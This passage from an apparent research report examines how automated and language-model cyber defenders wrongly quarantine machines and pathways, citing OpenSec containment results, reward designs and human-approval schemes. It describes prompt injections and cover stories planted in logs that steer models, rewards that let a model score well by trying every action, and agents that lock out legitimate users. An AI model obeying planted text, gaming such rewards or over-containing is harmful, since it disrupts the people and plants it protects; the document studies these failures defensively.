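*OpenSec* counts wrongful containment directly, though its defenders are language models investigating an incident in an office network. The model has 15 steps in which it can read logs, alerts and emails, isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, a simulated attacker moves from a phishing email to stolen credentials, other machines and finally the company's data.

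In January 2026, *OpenSec* reported results for four models, with 40 incidents each:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

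All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also contained something harmless. They took about four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. The models took between 46% and 63% of containment actions before looking up trustworthy evidence about the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate of wrongful containment, 45%, mainly because it acted less often. When it did contain something, it made a mistake in 72% of incidents, compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. With only 40 incidents per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's 45% rate runs from about 31% to 60%.

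The two models with the most wrongful containment also earned the highest rewards. Each correct containment earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 0.5, so by the same formula as for NetForge RL, containing a target raises the expected reward whenever the target is more than one-third likely to be malicious.

The reward also caps the total penalty for wrong containment in each category. Once a defender reaches the cap, each further mistake of that kind lowers its score only by the 0.1 step penalty. Suppose the cap were 0.5 and a defender isolated four machines, one of which was infected. Before step penalties, it would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 without the cap and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 with it. The four steps would reduce the capped score to +0.1. *OpenSec* acknowledges that a model can earn a high reward by trying every available action, and advises against using the reward alone to decide whether a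 model is ready for use.

*OpenSec* used these rewards only to score the four models, so the rewards did not cause the models' behaviour. The paper also describes a preliminary experiment that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same reward components. The trained model wrongly contained something in 70% of incidents and contained the real threat in 47.5%. One small experiment cannot show that the reward caused the wrongful containment, but it gives no sign that training on this reward makes a model more restrained.

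Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages describe an older generation of models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used newer ones, including Google's Gemini 4, in a simulated corporate network with 343 managed devices. The complete detection system, whose last stage is Gemini 4, found 61% of attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. Those false alarms are not containment actions, so the figures cannot show whether newer models contain the wrong target less often.

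Some mistakes may come from how the designer describes an action. When Castro and colleagues left the action "Remove" undefined in their instructions for CAGE Challenge 4, the language model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine, but the action deletes malicious processes. A count of wrongful containment should therefore separate errors in judging the evidence from misunderstandings of the action.

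### When an attacker wants the block

An attacker may also provoke wrongful containment deliberately, by creating evidence that leads the defender to close a pathway the attacker is not using. This is a false quarantine by the definition used here, even though an attacker is present somewhere on the network. In the eight-hour plant from the earlier example, an attacker who kept the pathway closed for nine hours would cause 536 units of harm without reaching the control network.

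*OpenSec* was designed with this danger in mind. Its incidents include prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read. The test counts a violation when the model acts on a detail, such as a machine's name, that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious instructions caused violations in 0% to 7% of incidents, and instructions written to fit the context did so in 15% to 25%. The results show that an attacker can influence what a defender acts on, though not every violation is a wrongful block.

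Planted text can also lead a model to miss real attacks. Canale found that a language model dismissed more of them when fields the attacker controlled contained cover stories. A policy that uses only traffic counts would not be affected by such text, but an attacker can change the counts by generating traffic. Ghanem warns that attackers can learn a control's threshold if it never changes.

The belief calculation assumes that harmless traffic produces high anomaly scores at a steady rate, such as in 15% of periods. An attacker who wants to provoke a block can produce high scores at will, so a high score becomes weaker evidence that the attacker is using this pathway. Over-isolation makes the attack more rewarding, because a policy that reopens slowly turns a brief provocation into a long closure.

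### Disruption to simulated users

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether finer controls could contain an attack with less disruption. Their system follows the zero-trust approach, in which a network checks every access request, even those from inside the network. One learned policy chooses where to concentrate or what kind of response to make, and a second policy chooses the action. The system can isolate a machine, withdraw its access rights, or restrict its incoming connections while still allowing approved traffic.

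On a 15-machine network in the Cyberwheel simulator, a two-level defender without the finer controls relied heavily on isolation. It stopped more attacks than a simpler learned defender but had more than twice the operational impact. Adding the finer controls reduced the impact from 180 to 50 and let fewer attacks succeed.

The improvement in security is a real finding about the simulator, but the reduction in disruption follows largely from its assumptions. Operational impact in Cyberwheel is the sum of penalties that Lee and colleagues set, with a high penalty for isolation and a low one for restricting connections. Security practitioners reviewed these penalties and thought them reasonable. The simulator also assumes that restricting connections never interrupts approved traffic, but in a real plant a restriction might break an unrecorded dependency. The penalty is the same for isolating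 an infected machine as for isolating a healthy one, so the total does not measure how much of the isolation was wrongful.

In a network of 1,010 machines, the simpler learned defender began isolating machines in large numbers. Lee and colleagues describe this as indiscriminate coverage, with both security and operational cost getting worse. Because security got worse, the extra isolation was clearly a fault, whatever the exact costs. This is the closest their results come to over-isolation.

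Lee and colleagues' second simulator, CAGE Challenge 4, provides a better measure because it records when users' work fails. They ran 50 episodes of 500 steps for each of three learned defenders.

The simplest defender spent most of its time investigating and rarely blocked traffic or repaired machines. The two-level defender did more of both, yet disrupted users significantly less, probably because attackers also interrupt users' work, so a timely block can prevent more disruption than it causes. The finer controls improved security further but left disruption about as low as before, so their large advantage in Cyberwheel did not reappear once the simulator measured users' work instead of adding up assumed penalties.

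These results suggest that not every block should be treated as a loss. But the published measure combines failures caused by attackers with failures caused by defenders, and omits how long each block lasted. A policy could keep the contractor's traffic blocked for hours after the danger had passed and still have a low total, if few users needed that traffic.

### What a proper test would measure

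Counting wrongful blocks is not enough, because a few long ones can do far more harm than many short ones. Two invented policies for the eight-hour plant show the difference, assuming the storage tank is empty at the start of each block:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| False quarantines per month | 20 | 2 |
| Length of each | 10 minutes | 12 hours |
| Hours wrongly closed | 3.3 | 24 |
| Cost to the plant | 3.3 | 1,672 |

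Policy B makes a tenth as many mistakes but costs the plant about 500 times as much. An evaluation of a firewall policy should report at least these measures for each pathway:

- **Hours wrongly closed:** the time a pathway was closed while no attacker would have used it.
- **Over-isolated hours:** the time a pathway was closed when the best policy, with the same evidence, would have had it open. This requires an exact solution, so it may be feasible only for a small model.
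- **Time to reopen:** the delay between the end of the danger and the reopening of the pathway.
- **Production lost:** the output the plant did not make, plus the cost of restarting it.
- **Attack damage:** the harm from leaving pathways open, without which a policy that never blocks would look perfect.

The average time to reopen can mislead when some pathways never reopen. If nine quarantines end after an hour and a tenth lasts until the simulation stops, averaging only the nine gives one hour and leaves out the longest closure. The evaluation should therefore also state how many pathways were still closed at the end. Ghanem proposes measuring the rates of unnecessary adaptations and successful rollbacks, which would also help.

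Measures of resilience can miss over-isolation if they count only what the attacker does. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, track how well a network recovers during an attack. In simplified form, their measure of harm is

harm = Σ (steps in which the attacker disrupted a service × cost per step),

added up over all important services. Suppose an attacker disrupts the login service for 5 steps and the defender then blocks it for 60. The formula counts 5 steps, although staff could not log in for 65. Counting every step in which the service was unavailable, whatever the cause, would correct this. Cadet and colleagues also calculate the measure separately for short stretches of each run, which shows when a network recovers, and a quarantine test could do the same.

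The test also has to include long periods without an attack. Every *OpenSec* episode is an incident, and an attacker is present in every MiniCAGE episode. If a plant is attacked on one day in 1,000, nearly all its opportunities for false quarantine fall on the other 999. The attack-free periods in the test should include maintenance visits, software updates and other harmless events that look suspicious.

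An evaluator can measure the production lost to a quarantine by running the same simulated week twice, once with the block and once without it. Canale's simulator allows this kind of comparison because it keeps every original event unchanged when the experimenter adds something new. Any difference in the plant's output then comes from the block and its consequences, not from chance.

Canale also ranks detectors by how many attacks they find within a fixed number of false alarms. One set of simple signatures found 73% of attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100. A quarantine test could report how many attacks a policy stops while wrongly closing the pathway for no more than, for example, one hour a month. Testers should repeat the test with an attacker who tries to keep the pathway closed, and with several separately trained copies of the policy, because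 one copy may reopen the pathway promptly while another never does.

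## Limits, approval and the case for automatic quarantine

The case for letting a policy close pathways without asking anyone has four premises:

1. Attacks move faster than the people who would approve a block.
2. Closing the pathway stops the attack.
3. Detectors are right often enough to act on.
4. A wrong block is cheap to undo.

If all four claims hold, waiting for approval only adds damage. Evidence supports each claim under some conditions, but plant engineers have good reasons to doubt that those conditions usually occur together.

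### Do attacks outpace operators?

Recent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give evidence of how quickly AI models can break into a network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

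Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Single steps of an attack can be very quick. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program worked, a task that AISI thought could take an expert about 12 hours.

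Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency says that AI is making attackers faster and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploit are not new.

Five hours is still long enough for someone in a staffed control room to make a phone call. The relevant time for a quarantine is from the first credible alarm to the first serious harm, which a test without defenders cannot measure. The premise is most plausible at night, or when analysts have more alerts than they can read. Mern and colleagues note that high false-alarm rates already leave many alerts unanswered.

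Speed also supports automation in general rather than learned policies in particular, because a fixed rule can close a firewall just as quickly.

### Does closing the pathway stop them?

Some of the best evidence comes from *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems*, in which Elicha and Lopez tested an automatic response system called EAIRS on a laboratory version of an energy plant with real PLCs, sensors and supervisory computers. EAIRS can ignore an alert, limit a device's outgoing traffic or its traffic in both directions, restrict logins, or stop unfamiliar processes.

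When an attacker tried to guess a device's password, EAIRS limited the traffic after about four minutes on average and the attack failed. When an attacker who already had a password began downloading malicious software, EAIRS cut the connection in about 0.8 minutes on average.

EAIRS had more trouble with a third attack. The attacker was copying data out of a device, noticed that EAIRS had changed the firewall settings, and changed them back. EAIRS also had to restrict logins and stop processes, and the device took about seven minutes to recover. Changing the settings back would be harder if the firewall were a separate machine at the plant boundary.

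Closing a boundary pathway also does not stop commands an attacker has already left inside the plant. The second premise therefore holds best early in an attack, when the evidence is usually weakest.

### Are detectors right often enough?

The EAIRS detector caught the password guessing and the large file transfers but missed the attacker's initial scans, the login with a stolen password and the search through the device's files. Elicha and Lopez do not report how often the detector raised an alarm during normal operation, so their experiments cannot show how often EAIRS would restrict a healthy device.

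When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, as in the earlier base-rate example, but a block that does little harm can still be worthwhile. The third premise therefore depends on the fourth.

### Is a wrong block cheap to undo?

A firewall can restore a rule in moments, and *SecODD*, the proposal for declaring when autonomous defences may act, cites quarantining a single machine as an action that defenders can reverse within minutes. From a plant engineering standpoint, however, restoring the rule may not restore the process, as in the invented eight-hour plant once its tank is full.

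All four premises hold for blocks that are short, affect a pathway the plant can do without for a while, and come before the attacker has reached the equipment. This is a reasonable case for automating the first half hour of a quarantine on the remote-maintenance pathway, but not for letting a policy cut every connection with no time limit. The practical problem is how to restrict a policy to blocks that meet these conditions, even if its reward is wrong.

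### A budget of closed hours

One method is to give the policy a budget. In a constrained decision process, the designer states a goal and a separate limit, instead of adding both into one reward. Let D be the expected attack damage per month, H the expected hours closed per month and B the budget. Training then looks for the policy that

minimises D, subject to H ≤ B.

The usual way to solve this turns the limit into a price λ for each closed hour, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps:

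- adjust the policy to reduce D + λH
- replace λ with λ + η(H − B), or with zero if that is negative

The number η sets how far the price moves each time. The price rises when the policy exceeds its budget, because H − B is then positive, and falls when the policy stays below it.

Suppose the budget is 4 hours a month, η is 0.5, and an attacker on the open pathway does 100 units of damage per hour. With free switching, the policy should block when its belief exceeds λ/100.

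| Round | Price per closed hour | Belief needed to block | Hours closed per month | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5% | 3 | 4.5 |

The multiplier should settle between 4 and 5. It penalizes closed time as a fixed penalty would, but the designer chooses the limit in hours and training finds the size of the penalty. Engineers can debate a limit of four hours a month more easily than a penalty of 4.5. The same limit also works if someone multiplies every attack penalty by ten, because the multiplier rises tenfold too and the best policy stays the same.

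A budget can also cause over-isolation. In this formulation, closed time carries no penalty until the budget runs out, and almost any closure prevents a little expected damage. The best policy will therefore use all four hours even in a month when the plant would be better off with no closures. To prevent this, the designer should keep an accurate penalty for closed time in D and use the budget as an additional limit.

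### Four hours a month, all at once

Because H is an average, the budget cannot distinguish between these two policies for the eight-hour plant, assuming the tank is empty when each block begins:

| | Many short blocks | One long block |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 24 ten-minute blocks a month | One 48-hour block a year |
| Average hours closed per month | 4 | 4 |
| Cost per year | 48 | 4,436 |

Both policies meet the limit exactly, but the second costs the plant about 92 times as much. Replacing the budget of hours with a budget of 10 cost units a month would exclude the second. The new budget would still allow the same two-day block once every 37 years, which a plant manager may or may not accept.

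A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 5% of months. The long block falls in one month out of twelve, or about 8%, so every month in the worst 5% would contain it and their average cost would be 4,436. This kind of limit catches rare disasters, but estimating the average during training takes many simulated months.

If the penalty weight were updated on a live plant, an attacker could also provoke false quarantines until the policy exceeded its limit and the weight rose, then attack once the policy was less likely to block. It is safer to fix the weight after training and let people review it.

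The closest published design among industrial-style simulations, by Dutta and colleagues, checks limits outside the reward. Before the policy acts, a solver tests whether the proposed action would break a known requirement, such as a limit on energy use. If it would, the action never reaches the network, and the policy receives a penalty and must propose another. In their experiments, this check raised the average reward by 17% to 70%.

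The system checks the limit on losses from wrongly reinstalling healthy devices only after the action, because nobody knows until then which devices were healthy. A penalty at that point may improve the next decision but does not undo the loss. For a firewall, a limit on the length of a single block should be checked before the action, since the length is known in advance.

### Action masks and protected pathways

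An action mask applies such a check at every step. The policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Wilson and colleagues add a huge negative number to the score of any forbidden action, which makes its probability practically zero. If "block" scores 3 and "wait" scores 1, the policy normally blocks 88% of the time. If "block" is masked, the policy always waits, whatever reward it was trained on.

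Most of the masks in Wilson and colleagues' ship simulator encode simple logic. For example, the policy cannot restore a machine it has not contained, or give a machine a new command while an earlier one is still running. The masks also made learning much faster. In the easy setting, policies reached their best performance in under 100,000 steps with masks, compared with about a million without them. Wilson and colleagues warn that whoever deploys the policy must keep the same masks in place, because the policy has never learned what to do without them. They suggest masks for safety-critical limits as future work.

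A plant could use masks to prevent the policy from closing certain pathways, such as one that carries a control signal or provides the only outside view of a dangerous process. A mask gives a stronger guarantee than a large penalty, because a policy may still close a pathway when the expected reward outweighs the penalty. But a protected pathway also stays open to attackers, so it needs another defence, such as a data diode or a filter that passes only a few expected commands.

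Masks can also depend on the state of the process. For example, a mask might forbid any block that would last longer than the storage tank will take to fill. The software applying the mask would then need the tank level throughout the quarantine, but if it runs on the office side of the firewall, the block could cut it off from that reading.

Dutta and colleagues propose that the defender could learn some of these protections itself. If ending a particular connection always causes an intolerable loss, their system learns to leave it alone, but only after the loss has occurred several times. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real plant would have to stop repeatedly before the policy learned something its engineers could have written down beforehand.

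### A timer can reopen to the attacker

EAIRS uses a timer to end its restrictions and return the device to its earlier settings. Elicha and Lopez measured how quickly EAIRS responded to attacks, but not what happened when it restored the settings while an attacker was still waiting.

A timer prevents an endless quarantine and protects the plant if the software crashes during one. But an attacker who learns that every block lasts 30 minutes can stay quiet until the block ends. A longer timer gives staff more time to investigate but brings the plant closer to a shutdown.

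When a timer expires, the system should therefore require a person to decide whether to reopen the connection. It could call a second person, or allow only the first stage of the staged reopening described earlier. Some plants may still prefer to reopen without an answer, because a shutdown that is certain can be worse than a small chance of an attack. How long to wait depends on who is available to answer.

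### Who has to say yes at two in the morning

A plant can require human approval for blocking, for reopening, for both or for neither. Suppose an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. in the eight-hour plant. There is a 5% chance it is real, and an attacker on the open pathway would do 1,000 of damage per hour. An on-call security engineer answers after an hour, approves the block if the policy requires approval, and takes another hour to find out whether the attack is real.

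A policy that may reopen the connection without approval does so after 30 minutes if the anomaly scores are low. It therefore reopens after every false alarm, but also during one in five real attacks, because the attacker is keeping quiet. The table gives the expected cost until the engineer finishes the check. The last two columns cover the case where nobody answers until 7 a.m.

| Approval needed for | Answer within an hour | Answer at 7 a.m., tank empty at 2 a.m. | Answer at 7 a.m., tank half full at 2 a.m. |
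|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 57 | 80 |
| Blocking | 56 | 256 | 256 |
| Reopening | 6 | 26 | 616 |
| Both | 51 | 251 | 251 |

Blocking automatically and requiring approval only to reopen the pathway is the best arrangement as long as the plant can run alone. Waiting for approval to block would leave the pathway open to a possible attacker, while a delay in reopening does little harm. When the tank is half full, this arrangement becomes the worst, because the plant stops at 6 a.m. with nobody available to reopen the pathway.

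A deadline improves on all four. The policy must wait for approval until 5:30 a.m., half an hour before the plant would stop, and may then reopen without it only if the scores are still low. With the half-full tank, the expected cost falls to about 63. A plain timer that reopened at 5:30 regardless of the scores would have an expected cost of about 139, because it would let in every attacker instead of only the quiet ones.

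These results depend on the invented numbers. If closing the pathway stopped a reactor within a minute, requiring approval before blocking could easily be worth the delay. The example also assumes that one person can judge the whole problem, but the security engineer may know little about the tank and the operator on shift may know little about the alarm. A sensible arrangement would have the operator report how long the plant can wait and the engineer estimate how likely an attack is.

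### Declaring the conditions in advance

*SecODD*, published in October 2026, describes how an organisation can declare which assets its defensive agent may act on, at what times, with what kinds of data and with which responses. It adapts the idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in declared conditions. In the paper's worked example, the agent may isolate test machines by itself, but two people must approve action against a service that customers use.

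The agent is always in one of four states: limited to giving advice, allowed to take actions that staff can quickly reverse, allowed to take high-impact actions that people have authorised in advance, or stopped altogether. The organisation has to rehearse reversing each action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until a new rehearsal succeeds.

In the earlier example of the wrongly isolated server, the agent passes three of the framework's four checks: its logs are complete, a qualified person could have overridden it in time, and staff had rehearsed the reversal. It fails the fourth because the organisation had not included the data migration in the declared conditions. Customers still lose their service, so even a reversible action can cause harm. For a plant, recovery time should run until production resumes, not just until the firewall rule is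 restored.

In a second scenario, a clock drifts during maintenance and one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks out legitimate users across the organisation. A quarantine could start the same sequence in a plant by blocking time signals from the office, and each new failure would look like more evidence of an attack.

Both scenarios are worked examples, and nobody has measured whether the framework reduces wrongful isolation in practice. The framework also relies on an accurate calendar of planned work. Still, a plant manager can read and sign a declared list of conditions, which they couldn't do with a neural network.

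### Rules first, learning for the unfamiliar

EAIRS applies expert rules to the alerts they cover and passes the rest to a learned policy. Each type of response has a reputation score that starts at 100 and falls if another alert arrives soon after EAIRS uses that response. When the score drops too low, EAIRS passes the alert to the learned policy instead of following the rule. This keeps most decisions readable, but the learned policy gets the unfamiliar cases, where mistakes may be hardest to foresee.

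The learned policy's reward for one response, before EAIRS multiplies it by the importance of the device, is

- 1 − c, if no further alert arrives
- (h − 1) − c, if one does

where c is the cost of the response and h is the device's health according to the detector, from 0 to 1. Elicha and Lopez also describe a variant that rewards improvement in h.

Suppose the reward function subtracts 0.4 for limiting traffic and 0 for doing nothing. If a harmless upload ends by itself, doing nothing earns 1 and limiting traffic earns 0.6, so the policy learns to wait. If the upload continues and the detector puts the device's health at 0.5, doing nothing earns −0.5 and limiting traffic still earns 0.6, so the policy learns to interrupt legitimate work because doing so silences the alarm.

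Multiplying by importance does not change which action scores higher, because it scales the benefit and the penalty equally. Doubling the importance, for example, gives scores of −1 and 1.2. The penalty applies once per response, however long the restriction lasts, so only the timer prompts EAIRS to lift it.

Elicha and Lopez describe an earlier system by Bashendy, Tantawy and Erradi (2024) whose reward is closer to what a plant operator wants, because it includes the quantity and quality of production and how near the process is to a hazardous state. The policy can block traffic and change firewall rules. On a model of a chemical reactor, it performed 59.5% better than rule-based systems.

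### An agent that ranks the options

A policy can also do only the preparation and leave the decision to a person. In *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Assessing the Consequences of Cyber Mitigation Techniques* (2023), Merz and Morales Rosado proposed an agent that would estimate how each quarantine affects an industrial system, then rank the options by how well they work and how little they disrupt essential operations. They planned to train it against a second agent that learns to attack.

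One of their two designs would help a person choose what to do. The other could isolate, patch or move equipment by itself, and its design includes reconnecting equipment from the start. But the paper describes only a concept for electrical systems with regular traffic. Development had not begun, and the researchers were still looking for funding.

A single ranking hides how the agent weighed security against production. Suppose it estimated these consequences:

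| Option | Attack damage remaining | Harm to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything open | 50 | 0 |
| Close remote maintenance | 15 | 5 |
| Close office logins | 20 | 30 |
| Close every pathway | 5 | 60 |

Closing office logins is worse than closing remote maintenance on both counts, so the agent can rule out that option without knowing anyone's priorities. The other three options involve a trade-off, and the agent could show both columns and let a person choose.

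Multi-objective methods treat security and continued operation as separate goals. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and Bater (2024) trained defenders on a simple network game to stop attackers and keep critical functions available to users, rather than combining the two goals in a hand-weighted sum. Guarino and Faramondi, in *Hybrid knowledge-based decision support system for intrusion response in industrial cyber-physical systems*, used experts' judgements of each industrial response to choose those that minimised both the remaining risk and the harm to the plant's operation. They demonstrated the system on a laboratory case study.

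Someone has to be awake to read ranked options, so they work better for decisions about reopening a connection, which can often wait an hour, than for the initial block.

### What officials say about AI in industrial control

The main official guidance is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies. It is voluntary and covers AI in general, so it does not specify whether a learned policy may close a boundary firewall.

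CISA and ASD's ACSC do, however, advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, and ask operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real events occur.

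The agencies place autonomous defence of OT and IT among the systems at the business levels of the Purdue model, outside the plant's control layers. That seems to leave room for a boundary firewall to block traffic automatically, as long as the plant can run without the blocked pathway. If the pathway carries a control signal, closing it changes the process just as moving a valve would, and the advice to involve a person should apply.

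The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which a plant stops using an AI system and returns to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a plant could switch off a quarantine policy if a single block outlasts its approved limit. Staff would then take over the firewall, which they can do safely only if they have practised. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose those manual skills.
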